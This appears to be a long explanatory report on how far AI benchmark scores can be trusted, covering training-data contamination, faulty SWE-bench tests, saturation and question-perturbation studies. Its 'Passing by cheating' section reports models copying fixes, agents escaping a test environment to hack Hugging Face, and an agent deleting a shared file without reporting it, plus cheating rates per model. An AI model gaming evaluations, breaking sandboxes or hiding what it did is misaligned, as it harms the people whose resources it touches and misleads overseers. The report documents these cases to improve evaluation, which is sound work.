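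Leaks also didn't explain all of the drops. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K, but the relationship was loose, and one of the models with the largest drops assigned it a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggested that some developers had collected training data similar to GSM8K, or had chosen which version of a model to release based on its GSM8K score.

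The models in that study are long out of date, so its figures can't be used to judge current ones. The method also works only for a limited time, because the team had to send the questions to companies' servers to test commercial models and had promised to publish the whole set by June 2025 at the latest.

### Soft contamination in Olmo 3

Because Olmo 3's training data is public, Spiesberger and colleagues could search it for items that match test questions in content. They searched 1% of the text from the first training stage and all of the data from the later stages, called post-training. A program converted each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. For each test question, they took the closest matches and had a Google model judge whether learning to solve each match would be enough to solve the question.

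The researchers found at least one equivalent for every MBPP task and for 75.9% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No single one of the developers' usual filters removed more than 6.5% of these matches. The judge missed some true matches, so the real numbers are probably higher. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-matches in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

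The definition of an equivalent is broad, however. In 63% of the CodeForces matches and 43% of the MBPP ones, the two problems had different statements and shared only an algorithm. For example, one MBPP task about counting zeros and ones matched a textbook exercise on finding the largest sum in a list. A programmer who recognised that connection would get credit for it. MBPP also includes tasks as basic as finding the volume of a sphere, which any large collection of code will contain, so the 100% figure partly reflects how elementary MBPP is.

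The fine-tuning experiments test whether such items raise scores. The researchers split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of one half, and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether any improvement carried over. From MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, they used only the murder mysteries, each with two suspects. The equivalents were new stories built on the same clues. All scores are percentages.

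| Benchmark | Extra training | Practised half | Unpractised half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Equivalent items | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | Merely similar items | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded items | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
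| ZebraLogic | Merely similar items | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Equivalent items | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Merely similar items | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The most striking result was on MuSR, where training on equivalents of half the questions raised scores on the other half by 20 points, while the score on True Detective, another set of mysteries, barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalization* because the improvement extends to new questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The merely similar items, which were the non-equivalent training texts closest in meaning to the test questions, produced little or no gain, so training on the same broad topic doesn't explain the result.

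The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Rewording had almost no effect on ZebraLogic scores, and about half of that test was already in Olmo 3's training data. On MBPP, the 7-point gain on the unpractised half is only about 1.5 standard errors, assuming the two scores are independent.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to imitate a realistic amount of contamination. They mixed four equivalents of each practised MuSR question into 10,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned three models for ten passes. On the unpractised half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on ordinary examples alone. It is debatable how realistic this was, because the rate of four in 10,000 came from MBPP, and the search had found no equivalents of MuSR questions. The researchers also added equivalents of all 125 practised questions at once, so the equivalents made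 up 5% of the training examples.

### Why a gain on unseen questions is weak evidence of a general skill

Success on questions held back from training doesn't prove that a model has learned the skill, though researchers often treat it as proof. In the MuSR experiment, for example, a program generated all the mysteries from the same kind of outline, with clues about each suspect's means, motive and opportunity. A model that practises on half of them can learn how these stories work, which helps with the other half but not necessarily with any other kind of reasoning.

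GSM1k, a new test written in the style of GSM8K, could expose models that had learned GSM8K's particular questions. But if a model scored as well on it as on GSM8K, the result could not show whether the model had learned to reason about quantities or had learned how to handle that style of word problem.

But the evidence that the MuSR gains were narrow is not strong either. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on True Detective before and after training, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The best-matched pair was MBPP and HumanEval, which are both sets of short Python tasks. Training on equivalents of MBPP items raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the improvement did carry over. The control with merely similar items is also weak for MuSR, because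 nothing in the searched data closely resembled its mysteries.

Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and say their results suggest that benchmark gains are "partially shallow" but not illusory. They also raise the objection to their own project that shallow generalization may be good enough for most users if developers can bring all common tasks into the training data. This is close to what the coverage view would predict, and it means that uncommon tasks are where to look for failures. For ordinary benchmarks, they recommend also reporting a second test from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance.

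### Does keeping a test private help?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found no meaningful difference in saturation between those with public questions and those with private ones. They judged 29 of the 60 to be highly saturated. If leaked questions were the main reason that scores rise, benchmarks with private questions should saturate more slowly.

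Their measure of saturation compares the gap between the first- and fifth-placed models with the standard error of that gap. On MATH-500, for example, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, too close for the test to separate them. The measure also counts a benchmark as saturated if the leading models cluster well below the maximum. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, was rated as very highly saturated even though its top scores were about 79%. That could mean that the models have stopped improving on the test, or that the test is too imprecise to distinguish them.

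The count of 29 also depends on a statistical choice. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced each test's size with its square root, so that 1,000 questions counted as about 32. This makes the standard errors much larger. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test that keeps adding new problems, the gap between first and fifth place was 3.9 points, which is about half a standard error by their method but nearly three by the ordinary formula. When they used the full sizes instead, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band out of five.

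The finding about privacy is weaker still, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. With so few, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Its result gives no good reason to think that keeping a benchmark private slows saturation, but doesn't rule it out.

If private tests do saturate as fast as public ones, one explanation is that the models really have improved. When the leading models all get nearly everything right on a valid test, they may have mastered the task, and Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is then a sign of progress. Keeping the questions secret would make no difference in that case, because the models would not have needed to see them.

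Another explanation is that private tests resemble public ones. Developers who know a test's format and typical content can train models on similar tasks without seeing any hidden questions. The MuSR experiment shows how large the gain can be. Private questions can also leak indirectly, for example when a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older model that was given those questions.

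Saturation figures can't separate these explanations, because scores on private tests would rise under each of them. A properly guarded private test is better evidence than a public one because it rules out verbatim copying. To judge whether the skill is broader than the test, a reader also needs results from a test of the same skill that other people designed in a different format. If the model improves on both, practice for one benchmark is a much less likely explanation.

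## Checking whether the test marks answers correctly: the SWE-bench coding tests

Even if no model has seen a test, its scores are misleading when the answers are marked incorrectly. Programming tasks are especially hard to mark because many different programs can solve the same problem. Testers therefore run each solution and check how it behaves, but those checks can be faulty too. The SWE-bench family of coding tests is worth examining in detail because OpenAI promoted two versions, audited both in 2026, and withdrew its support for each.

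### How SWE-bench turns a software fix into a task

SWE-bench dates from 2023 and contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. As *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) describes, each task consists of the project's code at the time someone reported a problem, the text of the report, and the developers' eventual fix.

The projects are on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Programmers there call a problem report an *issue* and a proposed change to the code a *pull request*. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), SWE-bench's designers collected pull requests that the projects had accepted, and kept those that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests to confirm that these failed before the fix and passed after it.

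The model gets the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second group, called regression tests, already pass on the old code and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch counts as solving the task only if every test passes.

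The weakness of this method is that the developers wrote their tests to check one particular fix they already had, and had no reason to make the tests accept every other fix that would work.

OpenAI tried to remove the worst cases in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the benchmark itself, 93 software developers checked the tasks for vague descriptions, unfair tests and other major problems, with three developers assigned to each task. They rejected 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks they reviewed, a figure that *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) takes from OpenAI's report. The final set, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks, and AI developers soon quoted scores on it whenever they released a model. Epoch AI once estimated that 5–10% of the tasks still had errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

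### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that o3, one of its reasoning models from 2025, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and whenever one of them flagged a fault, another team checked it. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

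The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a *narrow* test, which fails correct solutions because some detail of their code differs from the original fix. One example comes from pylint, which includes a tool for drawing diagrams of programs. A user opened an issue asking for the tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, but the issue never mentions it. If a model correctly solves the problem but gives its function another name, the test file stops with an import error before any tests run.

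Another 18.8% had *wide* tests, which check for behaviour that the description leaves out. A user of sympy, a mathematics library, reported that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic missed the root zero. The developers' pull request fixed this along with two other problems, and its tests cover all three. The SWE-bench task describes only the missing root. Models often fixed that correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems. The remaining 5.1% had faults that fit neither type.

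The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks the engineers examined, which were ones that o3 found hard. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could fairly pass those 82, and the rest were marked correctly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model's 80.9% was already close to that, so the slowdown was poor evidence that models had stopped improving.

### What the models recited

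OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that the company identified as almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced the parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and the correct version was 4.1.

To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, its description, the developers' fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. Where the evidence of a leak was strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the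 examples before OpenAI published them.

| Model | What GPT-5 supplied | What the model recited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The identifier and part of a sentence from the issue | The file, the method and the exact condition that the fix added |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The identifier and the subject of the change | The file, the method, a comment word for word and the four lines of code that the fix removed |
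| Gemini 3 Flash | The identifier | Details of the issue, the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change |

No one could guess details like these from the prompts, so all three models had almost certainly trained on some of the fixes, whether from the benchmark or from the projects' public code. It's much less clear how much this raised their scores. OpenAI said that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, but did not publish how much more likely, or how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite.

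The leaks and the narrow tests distort scores more together than either would alone. On the pylint task, a model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass, while a model that is better at programming but wasn't trained on the fix will probably fail. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting Verified scores, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for now. When OpenAI had questioned models about Pro in the same way, it had found fewer and milder leaks, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

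### SWE-Bench Pro, recommended in February and rejected in July

The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and many of the tasks need changes to several files. Its designers anticipated the pylint problem. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) explains that when a fix adds new functions or classes that the tests will call, the task description includes an "interface" giving their names and locations. A working solution should therefore not fail just because it uses an unexpected name.

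The best score on those 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one, AI *agents* (models that work through a task by running commands and reading the results) inspected the code, ran the tests and studied the failed attempts. A researcher made the final judgement and counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

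Narrow and wide tests appeared again, and OpenAI now called them overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, respectively. Some tasks also had misleading descriptions, and others had tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

If about 30% of the tasks are broken, any score above about 70% must include passes on broken tasks. The leading model had already reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The agents' count leaves only 531 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. On the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Weak tests explain some of these passes, but the agents found weak tests in only about 30 tasks and the engineers in about 69. The model must have passed the others in some other way, such as by guessing an unstated detail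 correctly, remembering the original fix, or copying.

OpenAI's timing drew suspicion. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news report published two days after the announcement, pointed out that xAI's Grok 4.5 model had just overtaken OpenAI. It quoted users who accused OpenAI of changing the test because it couldn't bear to lose.

That is a good reason to want evidence from someone else, and two other companies have also found problems with the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Then in October, Scale AI, the company that maintains SWE-Bench Pro, released a revised version after it too found extensive faults.

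### Ability that the faulty marking had hidden

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes that revision. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which leaves 642. The 480 affected tasks far exceed OpenAI's estimate, partly because the team changed only the files that control grading for 223 of them, for example to stop the grader from running unrelated tests. Another 141 tasks had tests that depended on something the instructions never stated. When the team edited a task's instructions, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix had to solve the task from the new text alone.

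One task was to write a scanner for the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, models followed the instructions and reported its folder name, "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No system had solved the task, but after the team added an instruction to remove ".app", all five systems they describe solved it. The team looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every system had failed the original version of 18 of them, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

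On the full revised test, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. The old marking had therefore understated what models could already do, and the remaining failures on the original test were often due to faults in the test rather than limits of AI.

Still, 99.4% is not simply a corrected version of an older score, because the new instructions tell the solver more and the team discarded many of the tasks it couldn't repair. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that the fixes were public before the models were trained, so the models may have passed some tasks by remembering the fixes.

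### What an unstated requirement costs

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured how much harm these omissions do, mainly using data from SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark, which has 98 graded tasks and 35 published runs. Ding wrote a program that compares every name, file path and fixed value in the tests with the task description. In 25 of the 98 tasks, at least one test depended on a name or path that the description left out and a solver could not infer.

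Units of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. To check the cause, Ding took correct solutions and withheld one hidden name from each. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests no longer compiled, so one missing name almost always makes an otherwise correct solution fail.

Removing the affected tests barely changed the models' ranking, though it shifted scores within individual projects. This fits Hardt's view that a benchmark's ranking is usually more trustworthy than its percentages. The omissions favoured models that reproduced the original developers' names.

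A study from the following month, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), seems to contradict this. Aggarwal and Hu had one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model read each task's description and tests and judge whether a reasonable correct fix could fail. On tasks already known to be faulty or sound, the models flagged 89% of the faulty ones and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of Verified, even though it had been screened in 2024, and 35% of Pro. The top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

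A low success rate doesn't prove the failed patches were right, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests and then marked 2,186 failed patches again, and 61% passed. If all of those were correct, each of the 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 entries would change rank, some by up to ten places.

But loosening any test lets more patches pass. When the researchers applied the same loosening to tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of those came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected had missed a related case that the original test rightly checked. The gains for the 30 entries are therefore an upper limit.

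The two studies' findings on rankings also conflict less than they seem to. The largest gain exceeds the smallest by only 27 tasks, or about five percentage points. An entry that moved ten places must therefore have had about ten rivals within five points of it, and the order of entries that close is unreliable even when the marking is sound. Both studies are consistent with faulty tests lowering every score a good deal while leaving large differences between models in place.

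Some unstated requirements are fair, because any competent programmer would assume them. *TestJack* (2026) proposes using the models to distinguish these from unfair ones. If most of the models that passed a task did not meet an unstated requirement, the description was probably ambiguous. If most of them met it, a reader could infer it. The rule can give the wrong result when models misread the description in the same way.

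### Tests that accept wrong answers

Marking can also be too lenient. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. Dan and colleagues describe a Pro task to add a cache, a store that saves data for quick reuse. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never saved or returned any data would have passed. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks because the tests were insufficient.

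Aggarwal and Hu describe an earlier project, SWE-ABS, that produced tougher tests for Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 entries. If all those rejections were right, an entry that scored 75% should have scored about 60%. Loosening the overly strict tests would typically add up to nine points. The two errors are similar in size but shift scores in opposite directions, and their effects vary by model, so a reader can't correct a published score by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

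### Passing by cheating

An agent can also pass without doing the work, for example by copying the original fix from the internet or interfering with the marking program. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. While preparing the revised version of Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, about two thirds. The copying had inflated the model's score, but cheating on a task isn't good evidence that a model can't do it.

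In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

The best current figures on how often models cheat come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

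| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA reports the rates for the Claude models and Grok, and the last one is from Faisal. All are averages over scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, so they can't be used to work out how many of a model's passes on another benchmark were dishonest. That depends heavily on what the harness allows. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest rate in the table, yet it solved 94.9% of the revised Pro tasks. In that test, agents had no internet access, and the team marked each patch in a fresh copy of the project, where most kinds of tampering have no effect.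 Epoch AI takes similar precautions when it runs Verified, blocking network access and deleting the part of each project's history that contains the later fix.

A score is much less trustworthy if the harness had open internet access and no such precautions, particularly if the model often cheats elsewhere.

### What an audit trail should contain

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail, a record that lets outsiders check the marking. It should state:

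- how people reviewed the benchmark, and what they removed
- which names and other details the tests require without saying so
- what the designers did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

OpenAI published no such record for either of its audits. Ganhotra points out that the company released its findings but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, outsiders can't recalculate a model's score using only the tasks OpenAI judged sound, or check whether they agree with its judgements.

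Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard for the private benchmarks they quote at launches. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It did not say what the tasks were or how anyone had checked them, and gave no scores for other companies' models.

Designers can do much of this checking before they release a test. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 coding tasks that engineers wrote for the benchmark, each with its own grading program. The grader must give full marks to the reference solution, and zero to both the untouched code and a change that does nothing. For nearly half of the tasks, it must also correctly classify a set of trial patches, including valid alternatives, lazy attempts and deliberate attempts to fool it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that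 could be due to chance. Pigott chose tasks that are difficult for current models, so these scores don't conflict with the near-perfect ones on the revised Pro.

Publishing a full audit trail can give away the answers, because the next model may train on the list of hidden requirements. Pigott published 24 of the tasks with their graders and results, and kept the other 76 private. Outsiders can inspect the marking on the published tasks, but have to trust that the rest are equally sound.

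## Rewording and renumbering the questions

A model may pass even a private, correctly marked test by using a shortcut that works only for questions written in a certain way. Perturbation tests, which reword questions or change their numbers, can expose such shortcuts, but several well-known score drops came partly from changes that made the questions harder or less clear.

### The GSM-Symbolic study of 2024

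Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 word problems from GSM8K into templates. They marked the names and numbers that could change, set a range for each number, and added conditions, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. They then generated 50 versions of each problem, which made 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them.

Changing only the names had little effect on average scores, while changing the numbers lowered them. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the scores on the altered sets. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B scored almost as well on the altered sets as on the original questions. Scores also varied across the altered sets, with a gap between best and worst of over 12 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

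The largest drops came from adding an irrelevant detail. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by over 65% on questions like this. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant detail, usually didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

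### How much of the drop was real?

The variation between sets is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions would have a standard error of 4 points, and its best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points. The gaps of 12 and 15 points are smaller than that. They show that the models were unreliable on individual questions, but the scores of a pupil who makes occasional slips would also vary from set to set. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a November 2024 essay in ICLR Blogposts, urged researchers to use confidence intervals and hypothesis tests before drawing conclusions about something as poorly defined as reasoning.

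The average drop is harder to assess because the 5,000 altered questions come from 100 templates, fifty from each, and questions from the same template are not independent evidence. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open-weight models. They then re-estimated the drop 2,000 times for each model to see how much it depended on which templates were in the set. Each time, they drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, so that some were repeated and others left out, and kept all the versions of each template together.

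Only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, but chance alone would be expected to produce just one, so some models probably did get worse. The other 12 may also have been affected, because a drop of a few points is hard to detect with only 100 original problems.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. They measured number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, so each extra digit added about one to the total. After they adjusted for this, half of the remaining significant cases were no longer significant. When they reworded the worked examples in the prompt, or asked for a Python program instead of a written solution, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop in any of the four new formats.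 Part of the original effect therefore came from harder arithmetic, and part depended on the prompt.

The kiwi result has a different weakness, which is that details meant to be irrelevant may affect the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a repeat of that experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its irrelevant details, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each was really irrelevant and accepted only 117. A typical rejected detail was that some of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could well change the total.

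The drop was close to the original one with all 945 details, but with the 117 it was between 0 and 2 points for every model and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The version of GPT-4o tested was the same one that had fallen from 94.9% to 63.0% in 2024, so its smaller drop must come from the choice of details rather than from progress in AI.

This doesn't fully rule out that such details misled the models of 2024. GPT-5.5 may have kept the details that are easiest for language models to dismiss. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, would have kept 36% of the details, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, although the drops were indistinguishable from zero on that larger selection too. With 117 questions, a real drop of three or four points could also go unnoticed. According to the post, the questions are ambiguous because a solver may reasonably assume that a detail is there for a purpose. That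 argument is weak for the question about Oliver, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi and few people would conclude from the detail that he has 185.

### How to build a fair test

The first step in changing a question's numbers is to write down the rule that gives the answer, because a valid change keeps that rule. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question asks for the total. If *a* is April's number and *d* is the number to divide by, the answer is *a* + *a*/*d*, or 48 + 48/2 = 72. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) changed 48 to 30 and "half" to "a fifth", which gives 30 + 30/5 = 36. Writing that Natalia sold 5 clips in May would not be valid, because it would change the rule to *a* + 5.

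The next step is to check that the difficulty hasn't changed. With *a* = 30 and *d* = 5, the division is about as easy as before. With *a* = 3,016 and *d* = 13, the rule is the same but the division is harder, so the model could fail because of the arithmetic. The best check is to give both versions to people, as was done for GSM1k, and compare their scores. An easier check is to test the model on 3,016 ÷ 13 without the story.

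The numbers should also be chosen so that wrong rules give wrong answers. Suppose a model ignores the word "half" and adds the divisor to April's number. With 48 and 2 it gets 50, which is wrong, but if *a* and *d* were 4 and 2, it would get 6, which is the right answer.

The original and altered questions then need to be run under the same settings, with the same tools, instructions and answer length limit. The original questions also need a second run, to show how many answers change by chance. Suppose a model gets 24 of 200 questions right in the original wording and wrong in the altered one, and 10 the other way round. The net drop is 14 questions, or 7 points, with a standard error of about 2.9 points. If running the unaltered questions twice also changes the result on 30 of them, most of the 34 switches are ordinary inconsistency, and only the net drop is evidence about the effect of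 the rewording.

The study by Barker and colleagues shows why that second run matters. They automated the renumbering, had programs check every step, and produced 732 altered GSM8K questions. On these, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 74.2%, DeepSeek-R1 70B scored 80.6% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B scored 87.8%. Barker and colleagues report drops of 25.8, 19.4 and 12.2 points, but count these from 100% because they kept only questions that GPT-OSS had solved in their original form.

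That baseline is wrong for the other two models, which had never solved all of those questions. Gemma scored 81.4% on the full set of originals, so its drop could be as small as about 7 points. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.0%, so its drop could be as small as 2 points. The true drops are probably larger, since questions that GPT-OSS can solve are likely to be easier than average. A baseline of 100% is also too high for GPT-OSS, because it would probably miss a few of the same questions on a second try.

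On MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter and more regular problems, all three models scored above 96% after the renumbering, and GPT-OSS got all 570 MultiArith questions right. Barker and colleagues infer that models are more sensitive to new numbers in longer and more varied problems. But longer problems are also harder to rewrite correctly. A number may appear in two places, and if the rewrite changes only one, the question no longer matches its answer. Their automatic checks rejected many such cases but could have missed others. Having people solve a sample of the questions that all three models failed would show which explanation is right.

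### The Alice problem

Nezhurina and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by using a very small problem. Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does each of her brothers have? Each brother has the same 6 sisters as Alice, plus Alice herself, so the answer is 7. In general, if Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, the answer is *M* + 1, whatever *N* is. The tempting mistake is to answer *M*. With 4 brothers and 1 sister, the answer is 2, and the problem is no harder. The researchers kept both numbers at 7 or below, so large numbers can't explain a failure.

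They also asked simpler questions about the same family, to find out whether the models lacked some basic skill that the problem requires.

| Question about the family | Rule | Answer for 3 brothers and 6 sisters |
|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | *M* + 1 | 7 |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | *N* | 3 |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | *N* + *M* | 9 |
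| How many girls are there in total? | *M* + 1 | 7 |

Models that almost always failed the first question did well on the other three. The last question is the most informative control because it involves the same sum and has the same answer as the first.

GPT-4 answered each of four versions of the first question 60 times. It was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. With 60 attempts per version, the standard error of each success rate is at most 6.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap of nearly 100. The pattern was similar whether the prompt asked the model to think carefully or to give only the answer. This is one of the clearest known cases of brittleness, and it proves that GPT-4 could be extremely brittle. It doesn't show much about how often GPT-4 was brittle, because it comes from a handful of closely related puzzles, and Nezhurina and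 colleagues acknowledge that their variations are not very diverse.

Later models are harder to judge because the puzzle has been public since May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved nearly every version of it. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but failed badly on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. To see whether training on the puzzle could produce this pattern, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the original. Its score rose from almost zero to nearly perfect on most versions, but it still did poorly on the one with two people.

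The researchers therefore tested reasoning models on newer variants about friends and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8% on the friends variant, although it scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A smaller Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends variant. Across the new variants, the large reasoning models did clearly better than ordinary models of the same period, but most of them still succeeded on some versions and failed on others that were equally hard. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% and varied little, but they may have been trained on similar puzzles, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. All the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier.

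### Typos, padding and paraphrases

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested changes that real users might make to a prompt. They added typos and extra spaces, put stray quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, inserted a persona or an emotional phrase, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. A language model judged whether samples of the altered questions could still be answered, and three experts labelled some of the riskiest ones. All the crucial information was still there in 99.8% of the judged cases.

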